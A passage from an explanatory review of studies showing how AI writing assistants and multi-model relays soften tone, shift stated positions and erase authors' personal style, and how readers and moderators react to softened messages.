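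The researchers also measured the model's perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to the model. It was 2.45 for curt emails written by models and 38.96 for curt emails written by people. The second figure fell to 10.80 after the model was given examples. They point out that a customer fighting a bureaucratic company may need very strong wording to get through at all.

The same experiment also gives the best argument for polishing. Players acted as a human resources officer and wrote emails to settle awkward situations at work, while GPT-4o played the recipients and judged the results. People's own emails succeeded 23.5% of the time. In one scenario, where the player had to refuse a new employee a private office, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku each succeeded about 40% of the time when they wrote alone and almost always when they rewrote a person's draft. A polished email can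 therefore reveal less of the sender's irritation and still be more likely to get the result the sender wanted. But GPT-4o was the judge, and it may simply have favoured the way models write.

Llama also declined to rewrite 7.5% of the comments in the toxicity set, nearly all of them at the hostile end. The Qwen models almost never did this. Chen and Chen left refusals out of the 42% figure. If the refusal text had gone to the reader in place of the comment, retention would have been 31%. Chen and Chen describe the senders of the refused comments as silenced. That seems too strong for an ordinary writing assistant, because a person whose assistant refuses still has the draft and can send it. The word would fit an automatic system that rewrites messages on their way to the reader.

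### When half the senders polish

Platforms often use software to rank comments by hostility so moderators can look at the worst first. Chen and Chen simulated this with a pool of senders, some of whom had polished their comments with Llama, and a model trained on ordinary text. They repeated the draw 100 times for each share of polished comments.

When half the senders polished their messages, 73% of the truly hostile senders who wrote unaided were in the top tenth of the reader's ranking, where they belonged, compared with 6% of the equally hostile senders who polished.

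NDCG, the usual measure of ranking quality, barely reflected this when half the senders polished their messages. It is 1 when the most toxic comments appear at the top in the right order, and it fell only from 0.89 with no polishing to 0.85 at that point. It fell to 0.68 when all the senders polished. With half of them polishing, enough hostile people still wrote unaided to fill the top of the list, so a platform that watched only the overall score could miss the change.

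How much this matters depends on the moderator's goal. A moderator that only needs to keep insults off the page may be able to ignore a polished comment, but one that needs to find people building up to harassment will miss those who polish their messages. The simulation also uses Llama, the model whose polishing removed the most. Senders using Qwen3-14B would presumably be much easier to rank.

### Human readers and larger models

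All of MEZZO's readers are models, not people, and each trained reader comes from a single training run. The polishers are small open models, and the messages are in English. Each message also stands alone, whereas someone opening a polished complaint may have a year of earlier emails from the same customer. Leading commercial assistants may behave differently, although Chen and Chen say they have no evidence that these assistants compress tone any less.

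In the main study of *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 UK adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then produced another version, which the writer could edit. A separate group of 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On 100-point scales, they rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 3.7 points less angry, 3.5 less disgusted and 9.6 more optimistic.

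The drop in anger is in the direction MEZZO predicts, but it is small. It is also an average that includes paragraphs that may not have been angry originally, and cases where the model was given only a numerical opinion or bullet points and had to write everything itself. The closest case to polishing is when the model started from the writer's full paragraph. There, the average distortion across all the scales was 6.0 points when the model was asked to "improve" the paragraph and 4.8 when asked to "rewrite" it. It was 10.5 when the model started from only a numerical opinion.

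Röttger and colleagues also found the narrowing that Chen and Chen describe. Writers who seemed unsure in their own paragraphs gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence, while those who already seemed sure gained 2.6. This would make a writer's doubt harder for readers to detect.

For larger commercial models, the closest test is *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026). In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote 300 personal stories, including Reddit posts and transcribed oral histories, under three different requests. The study tracked 13 features of style, such as contractions, word length and emotional vocabulary.

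When asked to improve the stories, all three models changed each of the 13 features in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while emotional words rose by 14%. Van Nuenen reports the size of the effect as Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. The average was 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini. As with Llama and Qwen, the same request led to quite different amounts of rewriting depending on the model.

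One of the stories describes a breakup in breathless run-on sentences, ending with "I'm so lost and hurt and I can't stop crying." GPT-5.4 split up the sentences, corrected the spelling and ended with "I cannot stop crying". A reader would still know that the writer was in distress, which fits MEZZO's finding that distress mostly survives. But the writer sounds calmer, and a friend might respond less urgently.

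Van Nuenen did not measure hostility or ask people to read the stories, so we can't tell from the study whether GPT-5.4 would keep 42% of the toxicity signal or 94%. It does show that leading models from three companies still made large changes when asked for modest ones.

### Asking the model to keep the tone

When Chen and Chen told Qwen3-14B to leave the tone alone, it kept all of the toxicity signal because it had more or less stopped polishing. It changed only 2% of the tokens, fewer than when they asked it just to fix the grammar.

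Llama changed 37% of the tokens, about as many as before, and its messages came out around a third longer. It kept 64% of the toxicity signal, up from 42%, and 74% of the politeness signal, up from 67%, but distress retention fell from 86% to 82%. The wording of a request therefore makes some difference to how much tone survives, even when the amount of editing stays about the same.

Chen and Chen attribute the limited success to the ambiguity of exclamation marks, which may signal carelessness in one writer and fury in another. A model can't delete the careless ones and keep the furious ones without knowing something about the sender. The instruction doesn't supply that knowledge, so the safest way to follow it is to change very little.

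Commercial models show a similar pattern. When Van Nuenen asked them for improvements that preserved "the author's voice and emotional tone", the average effect shrank by 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76. The request more than halved the rise in emotional words but hardly reduced the loss of first-person pronouns. Users seem to have more control over what a model adds to a message than over what it removes.

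They don't fully control the additions either. In one story, the writer notices a stranger online whose username is "disgusting trash" and sends a kind message. Claude was told to preserve the writer's voice, but it added a "deep, almost instinctive need" to see people doing well and a happiness that was "not proud, not accomplished". The original writer had simply called the feeling the purest form of happiness. Claude's version would make the writer seem more reflective, and perhaps more troubled.

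Röttger and colleagues tested a 113-word instruction telling the model to preserve the writer's position on a political question. AI assistance made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme without the instruction and 6.2 points more extreme with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

A more elaborate method worked better. The researchers trained two models on the readers' ratings, one to predict how extreme an AI-written paragraph would seem and the other to predict the same for the writer's own paragraph. The assistant then produced several versions, and the system picked the one whose predicted extremeness was closest to that of the writer's own paragraph. This cut the distortion to 3.4 points. But the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI text to their own fell from 58.9% to 48.8%, partly, it seems, because the chosen versions also made them look less confident and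 less clear. Companies that want people to like their writing tools therefore have little reason to adopt the method. The researchers did not test it on anger.

### Changes to the writer's position

Tone and position are hard to separate in writing, and editing one often changes the other. Abdulhai and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini for a general revision of a student essay that mentioned "the death of an Arizona woman at the hands of a self-driving Uber". The model changed this to "the fatal Arizona collision involving an autonomous Uber", removing both the woman and the suggestion of blame. The student had also listed the arguments on both sides before supporting the cars. The model shortened the objections to a remark that the technology was imperfect.

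The three commercial models made large changes even when asked for minimal edits. They cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%, whereas students revising their own essays usually changed any class of word by less than 5%. For general revisions, positive words rose by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%, much less than the rough doubling described in the paper's summary.

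The models usually received a teacher's comments along with the essay, even when asked to correct only the grammar, which weakens the evidence about light edits. A model may have changed a student's argument because the comments criticised it. The comments can't explain all the changes, though, since the shift in emotional language was larger when the models had no comments.

MEZZO's results are more reassuring about small requests. When asked only to fix the grammar of short messages, its models changed no more than 6% of the tokens and kept at least 98% of the toxicity and politeness signals. Fixing typos in a two-line complaint will therefore probably not change its tone much. A model has more to act on when it is given a long essay with comments attached.

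Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 people in the US wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Some had no AI, and 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among people who had the model write much of the text than among those who had no AI. These heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the others were. They chose how much to use the model, though, and people with no strong view may be more likely to use it heavily.

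This seems to conflict with the finding that AI makes writers look more extreme. The most likely explanation is that the models had different information. In the political study, the model received the writer's opinion or draft and argued for it more forcefully. In the money essays, many people asked for text before they had settled on an argument, and a model given no position tends to present both sides. If so, a polishing tool is more likely to overstate a view than to neutralise it.

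Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, found that the direction of the change can depend on the topic. They asked nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, to improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. They used classifiers to score how strongly each post favoured or opposed the topic, and kept only the rewrites that stayed on the writer's side, since people would be unlikely to post one that contradicted them. Google's Gemma 3 12B still moved posts towards support on every topic except atheism, where it moved them towards opposition. Most of the other models behaved similarly.

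Tsirtsis and colleagues give the example of a made-up post saying that AI "might be a useful tool" for personalising education. The polished version begins "Let's embrace the potential of AI". The writer would probably call this livelier wording, but it also drops "might", which told readers how sure the writer was. *Stance Drift* (2026) uses its title for this kind of change, in which the receiver infers a different position from the one the sender meant.

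### Losing track of who wrote it

People judge tone partly by comparison with how someone usually writes. A colleague's one-line reply is a warning sign only if they usually write more. If an assistant makes everyone write alike, readers lose that baseline as well as the tone of each message.

Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, measured how much of a personal style survives. They trained software to recognise 50 bloggers, 20 users of email from the energy company Enron and 25 Reuters journalists from their original writing. A language model then rewrote messages the software had not seen, and the software tried to name the authors again. Their measure, the Idiolect Erasure Rate, is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points. (An idiolect is one person's own way of using language.)

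After a rewrite for clarity and professionalism, the accuracy of a style-sensitive recogniser in identifying authors fell from 81.5% to 15% on the blogs and from 71.3% to about 19% on the emails. Guessing would have scored 2% and 5% respectively. Accuracy on the news articles hardly changed, because each journalist covered a regular subject and the software could still use that to identify them. The main rewriter was a very small Qwen model, but GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash also reduced accuracy on the blogs and emails, by 52 to 61 percentage points.

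In a test with 20 bloggers, the software could identify every author once it had eight original posts from each. With rewritten posts, it levelled off at around half of the authors, even with more posts. Most of this loss remained when the assistant was told to preserve the author's voice. Asking it only to correct grammar caused a much smaller loss.

Van Nuenen's study used software to try to match each rewritten story to its original by style alone. The software correctly matched 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% expected from guessing. The models rank in the same order by how much they rewrote.

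These results are about software, and a close friend may still recognise someone from what they mention or how they sign off. Some people may also welcome the loss, such as a worker who reports misconduct and doesn't want to be identified from their prose. Malik and Awan accept that whether an assistant should preserve a person's style depends on the situation.

They also warn of "double erasure", where a heavily rewritten message no longer points to its author and also escapes software that looks for AI text. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, give this some support. They compared about 5,000 human texts with 39,916 that models had written from scratch and 273,420 that models had edited. The texts written from scratch shared a consistent style, with a wider vocabulary and less predictable word use, but the edited texts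 did not. Simple measures of style were much worse at telling edited texts from human ones.

Shan and colleagues found that neural networks trained to spot editing did considerably better than the simple measures, so some detection is possible. But an ordinary reader of a polite email has no such tool and can't tell whether the sender was calm or used AI to soften the message.

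## What happens to a message relayed through several models

*Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu, 2025) describes senders who use a model to expand a few bullet points into a formal email, and recipients who use another model to cut it back to bullet points before reading it. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens, but Gmail can already do both.

If the second model recovered the original bullet points, the exchange would waste only time. Two studies from 2026 tested what actually comes out, and they appear to disagree, since one found that moderate opinions became stronger and the other that strong feelings became weaker.

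### One model writes and another reads

*Stance Drift* tested nine models on 112 debate propositions, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and five stances from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly". Each model received a proposition and a stance and was asked to write an argument of up to 100 words that fitted the stance without naming it. A second call to the same model, with no memory of the first, read the argument and chose the stance it seemed to express. The study repeated this 100 times for each stance and proposition.

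The results form a transition matrix, with a row for each stance the sender starts with and a column for each stance the receiver can end up with. Each entry is the probability of moving from the row's stance to the column's, so perfect models would produce 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The table condenses GPT-5.4's matrix, averaged over all propositions.

| Sender's stance | Unchanged | Stronger, same side | Weaker | Opposite side |
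|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% | – | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Agree | 14.7% | 77.7% | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| Neutral | 70.3% | 29.7% (took either side) | – | – |
| Disagree | 13.6% | 86.3% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% | – | 0.8% | 1.1% |

The stance preservation rate is the average of the diagonal. For GPT-5.4 it is

(0.996 + 0.147 + 0.703 + 0.136 + 0.982) / 5 = 0.593

With the standard prompts, scores ranged from 0.438 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.686 for GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. Guessing would score 0.2.

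This average treats the five stances as equally common, so it overstates how often GPT-5.4 preserves a sender's stance if most people hold moderate views. If 40% of senders agreed, 40% disagreed, 10% were neutral, 5% strongly agreed and 5% strongly disagreed, GPT-5.4 would preserve about 28% of their stances.

Much of this loss occurs because people who agree and people who agree strongly usually end up with the same label. If the two groups are the same size, about 44% of the people GPT-5.4 labels as agreeing strongly merely agreed, and a receiver who knew this still couldn't tell which ones.

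### Where the opinions change

*Stance Drift* uses "polarisation" to mean the strengthening of moderate opinions. Polarisation accounted for about four-fifths of GPT-5.4's errors and was the largest kind of error for seven of the nine models. Every model strengthened moderate opinions more than it weakened strong ones, so the models weren't simply bad at judging strength.

Models also added opinions to neutral messages, which the researchers call deviation from neutrality. GPT-5.4 did this 30% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 69%. Overall, GPT-5.4 rarely flipped a message to the opposite side, but Meta's Llama-3.3-70B flipped 29% of plain "Agree" messages.

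To find out whether the errors came from writing the arguments or reading them, the researchers asked nine people to label 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned", 20 for each stance. The annotators labeled all 20 arguments meant to express "Agree" as disagreeing with the proposition. One of these arguments began, "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully." The errors in this case came from the writing, because GPT-5.4 could argue strongly for abandoning AI, but when it tried to express mild support, it argued for regulating AI instead.

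GPT-5.4 misread all 20 "Disagree" arguments as "Disagree strongly", although the annotators labelled every one correctly. A recipient who relied on the model's reading instead of reading such an email directly would have thought the sender more opposed than they were.

Individual annotators matched the majority label 74% of the time, compared with 47% for single readings by GPT-5.4. This comparison slightly favours the annotators, because each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority. The bigger weakness is that the test covers only one proposition, which is unusually extreme.

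### Remedies that mostly failed

The researchers tried several fixes on GPT-4o mini, which scored 0.570 without them. It scored 0.569 when they shuffled the order of the answers over five readings, 0.573 when they showed it worked examples, and 0.559 when they asked it to choose the stance in words before picking a letter. Telling the writer and the reader to check their own answers, which the researchers call reflection, gave 0.586. Removing the randomness from the reading step made no difference either, so the model wasn't switching between answers.

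GPT-5.4 gained more from reflection. Its score rose to 0.613, and to 0.637 when it was prompted to check as an impartial third party would. But "Agree" messages now flipped 25% of the time, up from 8%. The only large improvement came when the model was also set to medium reasoning effort, so that it worked on each task for longer before answering. The score then reached 0.775 and most of the flipping disappeared. GPT-5.4 preserved 72% of "Agree" messages, but its success with neutral ones fell from 72% to 61%.

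About a quarter of the messages still changed. The researchers suggest modelling longer chains by applying the matrix repeatedly. By that method, if plain "Agree" messages went through two rounds of writing and reading by GPT-5.4 with its standard prompts, only about 2% would still be "Agree".

### A hundred relays

Researchers study chains of models with a version of the children's game Telephone, in which each player whispers to the next what they think they heard. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts from model to model and found that a text's toxicity moved towards a common level more strongly than its length did.

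In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran much longer chains with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each call received only the previous call's output and an instruction to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent". After 100 relays, a final call rewrote the text for a human reader. They ran each chain 100 times.

The emotion study used five versions of a post about leaving a job after five years and moving to Seattle. The facts were much the same in each, but the feeling ranged from none to overwhelming. Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, rated each text from 1 to 7 for emotional intensity and for valence. Valence is how negative or positive the emotion is, with 4 as neutral.

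| Wording of the original post | Intensity at start | After 100 relays | Valence at start | After 100 relays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm changing jobs next month" | 2.30 | 1.06 | 5.12 | 4.16 |
| "I'm looking forward to it" | 3.16 | 1.83 | 5.51 | 4.91 |
| "I'm excited to start this new chapter" | 4.02 | 3.17 | 5.52 | 4.84 |
| "I'm thrilled but honestly kind of terrified too" | 5.05 | 1.50 | 5.89 | 3.01 |
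| "I'M SHAKING" | 6.75 | 3.65 | 6.12 | 3.93 |

Every post became calmer, but the two most emotional ones lost over three points each, while the others lost 0.9 to 1.3. After the relays, the thrilled and terrified writer sounded less emotional than the one who was merely looking forward to the move, and also sounded slightly unhappy. Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect that the relays removed the happy context and left the words about fear.

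When Ghafouri and Ferrara combined all five posts into one text, as a digest of several people's news might, the gap between the calmest and most intense passages shrank from 4.5 points to 1.3. MEZZO found the same narrowing for hostility.

### Which emotions survive

The kind of emotion often lasted better than its strength. In a companion study, writers who were angry, anxious, disgusted, joyful or hopeful shared the same news. After 100 relays, the rating model still identified anxiety as the main emotion in 96% of the anxious chains, anger in 94% of the angry ones and joy in 89% of the joyful ones. It identified hope in only 32% of the hopeful chains, because most of those texts had come to read as joyful.

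The original post accused the writer's old employer of corruption and "absolute moral bankruptcy", but 61% of the relayed versions came across mainly as hopeful and only 4% as disgusted. Someone who read only a relayed version might well miss the accusation.

The last step, writing for a human, removed more anger and anxiety than the 100 relays before it. The share of anxious texts that still read as anxious fell from 96% to 27%, and over half now read as hopeful. Anger fell from 94% to 59%, while joy barely changed. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that the model writes more positively because it was trained to be helpful. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

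This last step most resembles an email summary. But Ghafouri and Ferrara applied it only to texts already degraded by 100 relays, so their results don't show how much anxiety would remain if a model summarised the original post once.

### What readers made of the relayed posts

Ghafouri and Ferrara then showed about 200 people the calmest and most intense posts, either in their original form or as relayed versions. On a 7-point scale, readers rated the relayed version of the intense post as less genuine than the original (4.74 against 6.02) and were less inclined to offer the writer support (3.59 against 4.15).

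Part of this is unsurprising, because the relayed versions were no longer written as posts. The intense one had become a note saying that "the user" was feeling "a mix of high excitement and significant anxiety". The note describes the emotion fairly accurately instead of expressing it, which may be why readers' sense of understanding the writer's feelings fell only from 5.14 to 4.57. The rating model scored emotional language, so it would rate such a note as muted even though readers still learn that the writer is excited and anxious.

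The calm post fared worse. The relays changed the writer's last day at the old job into the first day at the new one and invented a search for housing near a light rail line. Readers felt they understood this writer much less well, at 3.35 against 4.57.

Relaying could also raise readers' trust in a text without good reason. In a separate test, a very tentative paragraph about artificial sweeteners came out citing "recent research" that people who use them make up the calories later in the day. The original contained no such finding, but readers' trust rose from 3.56 to 4.30. Trust also rose for a paragraph that had called the benefits of sweeteners "an irrefutable fact". That increase was probably justified, because the relayed version made a much more modest claim.

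### Why opinions strengthen while feelings fade

A message can take a stronger position while becoming less emotional. One argument that GPT-5.4 classified as "Disagree strongly" contains the claim that abandoning AI "would throw away major benefits," followed by a call for human oversight. It has no exclamation marks or signs of anger, so an emotion rater would probably call it mild. Röttger and colleagues found that AI assistance made the same writers seem more extreme and less angry to human readers.

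Counts of emotional words don't settle whether revision removes a writer's personal feeling. In the student essays that Abdulhai and colleagues studied, general revisions also increased the number of words associated with trust by 17% to 53%. But an essay about self-driving cars expresses little personal feeling to begin with, and an argument can contain more of these words without revealing the writer's mood.

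The tasks also pushed the messages in different directions. *Stance Drift* started from a label, so the model had to invent reasons, and a paragraph that gives reasons and few doubts tends to sound convinced. The reading step then required a choice between five options, and the choice was often the extreme one. Ghafouri and Ferrara started from a finished text and asked for its important parts, which probably don't include signs of emotion such as tears or capital letters when the reader is another program.

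Their results support this explanation. They relayed ten paragraphs about sweeteners that ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain, and all ten moved towards moderate confidence. The spread between them fell from 4.8 to 0.6 points on a 10-point scale. So strong claims can also get weaker when a model condenses them instead of arguing for them.

Relaying can also make a warning stronger. In one test text, a news article, a councilman who had voted against a library project called its timeline unrealistic. The relayed version stated "a high probability of schedule delays" as fact and left out who had said it. Only 1% of its readers could name the councilman, so almost none could judge the warning by its source.

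### How much of this applies to ordinary email

Nobody sends an email through 100 models, but a shorter chain might do much the same damage, because average intensity in the chains fell mostly within the first ten relays and then levelled off. However, the researchers took no emotion ratings between the original and the tenth relay, the range that would cover ordinary email.

Products that summarise a text only once are a better guide. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) compared news articles with summaries from three AI browsers. The summaries toned down the anger in 56% of the articles that expressed any, ranging from 42% for Comet to 73% for Edge, and added anger to only 2% of those without it. They reduced fear in 21% of the articles that expressed it and added it to 12% of those that didn't. A single pass can therefore mute anger,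 although results for news articles may not apply to personal messages such as a complaint to a landlord.

The studies also leave out the sender's chance to object. In *Stance Drift* no person wrote or checked anything, whereas people writing email with a model usually read the draft. *PersonaMail* (2026) observed people evaluating and refining drafts until they were satisfied. Seven of the eight people who used a tool with preset tones found the presets too rigid or not expressive enough. Such users would surely notice if a draft reversed their opinion, but they might not notice if it slightly strengthened it, and they never see the summary the recipient gets. Personal agents that send email for their users could also remove the sender's check of the draft.

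Neither study tested models from two different companies, a reply that corrects a misunderstanding, or a reader who has known the sender for years. Each could make the results better or worse.

In longer chains, much may depend on whether each model sees the original. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that stricter prompts and less randomness reduced the distortion from repeated machine translation but didn't eliminate it. Giving each model the original may work better. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026), agents played games with hidden rules and left a 300-character note for the next player. Players who inherited only the latest note learned less than one agent that remembered every game.

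Letting each note's writer reread the full record of earlier games recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest, without lengthening the notes. Instructions to record evidence or revise the inherited note helped little. Liu's notes were about rules, not feelings, but long email threads pose a similar problem. If an assistant builds each summary from the previous one, an angry remark left out of the first can't return in later ones, but an assistant that rereads the whole thread could still include it.

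## How people judge and act on softened messages

Chen and Chen's readers were language models, which can miss a writer's anger but can't be upset by it, give in to it or leave the conversation. In four other studies, researchers changed the tone of what people heard or read and recorded their feelings and decisions. Softening seems to affect decisions about a message much less than decisions about its sender.

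### Listening to a filtered voice

Lee, Nam and Lee (2024) began *Supporting Interpersonal Emotion Regulation of Call Center Workers via Customer Voice Modulation* by interviewing 12 call-centre workers, all women, with an average of six years in the job. Most saw a need for software to control a customer's volume automatically. One said that high-pitched voices hurt her ears. Another had a traumatic memory of very low male voices and felt stressed from the start of any call with one. A filter that deepened every voice would presumably make her calls worse.

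Several workers feared misreading callers. One pointed out that not all customers mean to express anger and that the worker's own response sometimes matters, so hiding a caller's emotions could cause needless conflict. An operator who can't hear that a stock answer is annoying the caller may well repeat it. Another worker said the system would have to show what was going on in some other way. An on-screen label could do that, but showing worry scores to call-handlers in Copenhagen did not change how many callers they referred.

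Lee and colleagues then recorded an actor playing a customer who demands a service the company can't provide. In one recording the customer complains rudely in a neutral tone, and in the other the customer complains aggressively. The researchers made three altered versions of each recording, one with the pitch lowered by 50 hertz, one with the rises and falls flattened into a robotic monotone, and one with both changes. Thirteen listeners, 11 of them university students and none of whom had worked in a call centre, heard all eight versions and answered questions on five-point scales.

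Listeners found the unaltered recordings the most stressful. Flattening the pitch reduced their stress with both callers, though the result for the neutral caller fell just short of significance on a second test. Flattening and lowering the pitch together reduced stress with the aggressive caller. Lowering the pitch alone made no significant difference. Lee and colleagues suggest that a monotone may help because it makes the call feel less like a conversation with a person. Some of the workers had objected to much the same effect.

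The filters also changed the emotion that listeners heard, and the version with both changes was furthest from the original. In that version, listeners disagreed more about how agitated the aggressive caller was (the standard deviation of their ratings rose from 0.37 to 1.04) but agreed more closely about how negative the caller felt. On average, listeners still heard the aggressive caller as more agitated and more negative than the neutral one under every filter. The filters didn't change the loudness or the words, which probably helped listeners tell the two apart.

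Lee and colleagues think flattening alone is the best compromise for aggressive callers. It kept the perceived emotion fairly close to the original, and the gap between how upset the caller sounded and how upset listeners felt was widest with this filter. But listeners also felt significantly less agitated than the caller sounded when the voice was unaltered, so the filter did not create that gap.

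This early pilot supports only limited conclusions. Listeners didn't have to answer the caller, so the study couldn't test whether calls go worse when operators misread a customer. They said they understood the altered recordings about as well as the originals, but with 13 people the study could have detected only a large loss of understanding. The results give some reason to expect filtered calls to be less stressful, but they don't show whether operators would treat callers differently.

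Companies can also help operators without altering callers' voices. NYU Tandon's *Your Call Center Rep Is Emotionally Exhausted* describes a later study, which found that a call centre's software logs detected workers' stress better than wearable devices did. A manager could use those logs to decide when to offer someone a break after a bad call.

### Deciding whether a comment is hateful

Content moderators, who decide which comments a website removes, also spend their working day reading hostile messages. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether softening the text would protect moderators and still let them do the job. The researchers asked 80 people, 11 of whom had moderated an online community, to act as moderators for a fictional Korean news site. Each person read 100 real comments, half of them hateful, rated how severe each one was and chose whether to delete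 it.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 20. The control group saw the original comments, with the target and the offensive expression marked. The second group saw the comments with a grey block hiding the target. The third group saw comments in which GPT-4o had replaced the offensive expression with a milder one. For example, "As expected, Korea's downfall is once again caused by women" was changed to describe an "embarrassing moment". The last group saw both changes and could click on either to reveal the original.

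| Group | Average severity of hateful comments (1–5) | Accuracy | Hateful comments deleted | Ordinary comments deleted | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.94 | 79% | 62% | about 4% | 18.1 |
| Target hidden | 3.56 | 75% | 54% | about 4% | 18.1 |
| Insult paraphrased | 3.66 | 80% | 67% | about 7% | 26.1 |
| Both changes, originals on request | 3.58 | 79% | 71% | about 13% | 25.2 |

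All three groups that read altered comments rated the hateful ones as less severe than the control group did. But the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, the share of decisions that matched the dataset's labels.

Park and colleagues point out that the group with access to the originals caught the most hateful comments. The figures also imply a cost. Because half the comments were hateful, accuracy is the average of the share of hateful comments deleted and the share of ordinary comments kept. For the control group, this gives

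ordinary comments kept = 2 × 0.79 − 0.62 = 0.96

The same calculation gives 0.87 for the last group. These moderators deleted about three times as many harmless comments as the control group, so they may simply have been more willing to delete comments. One person who read paraphrases supported this explanation, saying they made many decisions by imagining the worst case. The difference in hateful comments deleted was not statistically significant, so it could also be due to chance.

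The study also does not prove that softening is harmless. With 20 people in each group, paraphrasing could have lowered accuracy by about six percentage points or raised it by about eight.

The interviews suggest why accuracy held up. People who could see the original wording often relied on it, and one said that wording could decide whether a comment stayed even if the content was the same. People who read paraphrases paid more attention to what the comment claimed. Replacing "downfall" with "embarrassing moment", for example, keeps the claim that women are to blame for the country's troubles. Readers could also often guess the original insult, as with "a person with foggy mind".

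They also knew that the system had softened the text, and the interface underlined the altered words. Someone who receives a polished email usually gets neither the notice nor the underlining. The paraphrases were also unusually good. GPT-4o wrote ten for each comment, software discarded those that strayed too far in meaning, and two of the researchers picked the best three. A live system would probably make more mistakes.

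Softening caused problems when it changed the content. One moderator said the target mattered in the comment about Korea's downfall, because blaming criminals would not have been hate speech. In some comments, the system had hidden a mocking name for a nationality or for feminists, or replaced it with a neutral one. When people who had seen only the altered versions reviewed their decisions, they wanted to delete some of the comments they had kept.

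### The button that reveals the original

The last group's button addressed this problem by letting them click on the hidden or softened words to see the original text. In principle, a moderator could read the mild version of most comments and check the original only when unsure.

Park and colleagues interviewed half of each group. Of the ten interviewed from the last group, five often used the button to reveal the original wording, mostly because they couldn't judge a comment without it. One checked everything out of a sense of duty. Another found it less stressful not to look and revealed an original insult only twice in 100 comments.

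Of the 20 people in that group, 17 agreed that using the button to see the original insult helped them moderate, and none disagreed. Only 7 thought the button protected their well-being, while 11 thought it didn't. This makes sense, because clicking it exposes moderators to the insult. Still, some said that having to click gave them a moment to prepare.

If a platform deletes a softened comment and the writer appeals, the writer will defend the original wording, which the moderator may never have seen. Park and colleagues raise this as an open problem.

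### Whether the reader feels better

HateBuffer didn't improve its users' mood or make them less tired. On a scale from −24 to +24, the control group's mood fell from 12.0 before the task to 2.0 after it. It fell from 10.4 to 0.2 for people who read paraphrases, and from 10.4 to −0.3 for those who could also reveal the originals. Fatigue rose in all four groups, with no significant differences between them.

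Yet 75% of the people who read paraphrases agreed that the paraphrasing had protected their well-being. Park and colleagues suggest that the extra reading time may have offset the benefit of milder words, since the paraphrased comments took about 44% longer to read than the originals. Guessing at what had been hidden also takes effort. And 18 to 26 minutes may also have been too short for any protection to show, since professional moderators do this work for hours each day.

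Moderators found individual softened comments milder, but at the end they felt no better than people who had read the originals. This should lower confidence in the pilot by Lee and colleagues, whose listeners rated their stress straight after each short recording. A company that wants to know whether a filter protects its workers should measure how they feel after a shift, as well as ask whether they like the filter.

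### Judging the person who wrote the message

Moderators judge a comment, but the recipient of a personal message usually has to judge its writer too. Hagedorn, Klinger and Sassenberg tested this in two experiments, in which 1,532 people in the UK imagined negotiating with a bicycle repair shop that had already improved its offer a lot. Each wrote a one-sentence message saying how they felt about the shop's offers, and an assistant then advised them to sound friendlier or more assertive.

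For about half the writers, the assistant used a small language model to classify the message's tone and recommend the opposite. The rest got one of the two recommendations at random. Writers made any changes themselves, and just under half chose to revise. Tailored advice persuaded 57% of writers in the first experiment and 58% in the second, compared with 36% and 40% for random advice.

Writers were about as willing to become more assertive as to become friendlier, and slightly more willing in the second experiment. This suggests that whichever tone a writing tool recommends will often influence what its users send.

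In a third experiment, 408 other people played the role of the repair shop. Each rated ten messages on nine-point scales without knowing that an assistant had been involved. No one saw both the original and the revised version of the same message.

| Advice to the writer | What the recipient rated | Tailored advice: original → revised | Random advice: original → revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound friendly | Positive tone | 3.82 → 4.66 | 3.72 → 4.72 |
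| Sound friendly | Would enjoy working with this customer | 3.77 → 4.62 | 3.75 → 4.67 |
| Sound assertive | Negative tone | 3.73 → 4.17 | 3.72 → 4.47 |
| Sound assertive | Would make concessions | 5.20 → 4.71 | 5.16 → 4.19 |

Friendlier revisions raised both the perceived tone and the recipient's impression of the customer by nearly a point, or roughly half a standard deviation for tone and a little over a third for the impression. One writer had begun, "Frankly, your offers so far have been almost unacceptable". In the revision, the offers had "not been meeting my expectations", and the customer expressed appreciation for the shop's efforts. Both versions included the complaint about being overcharged.

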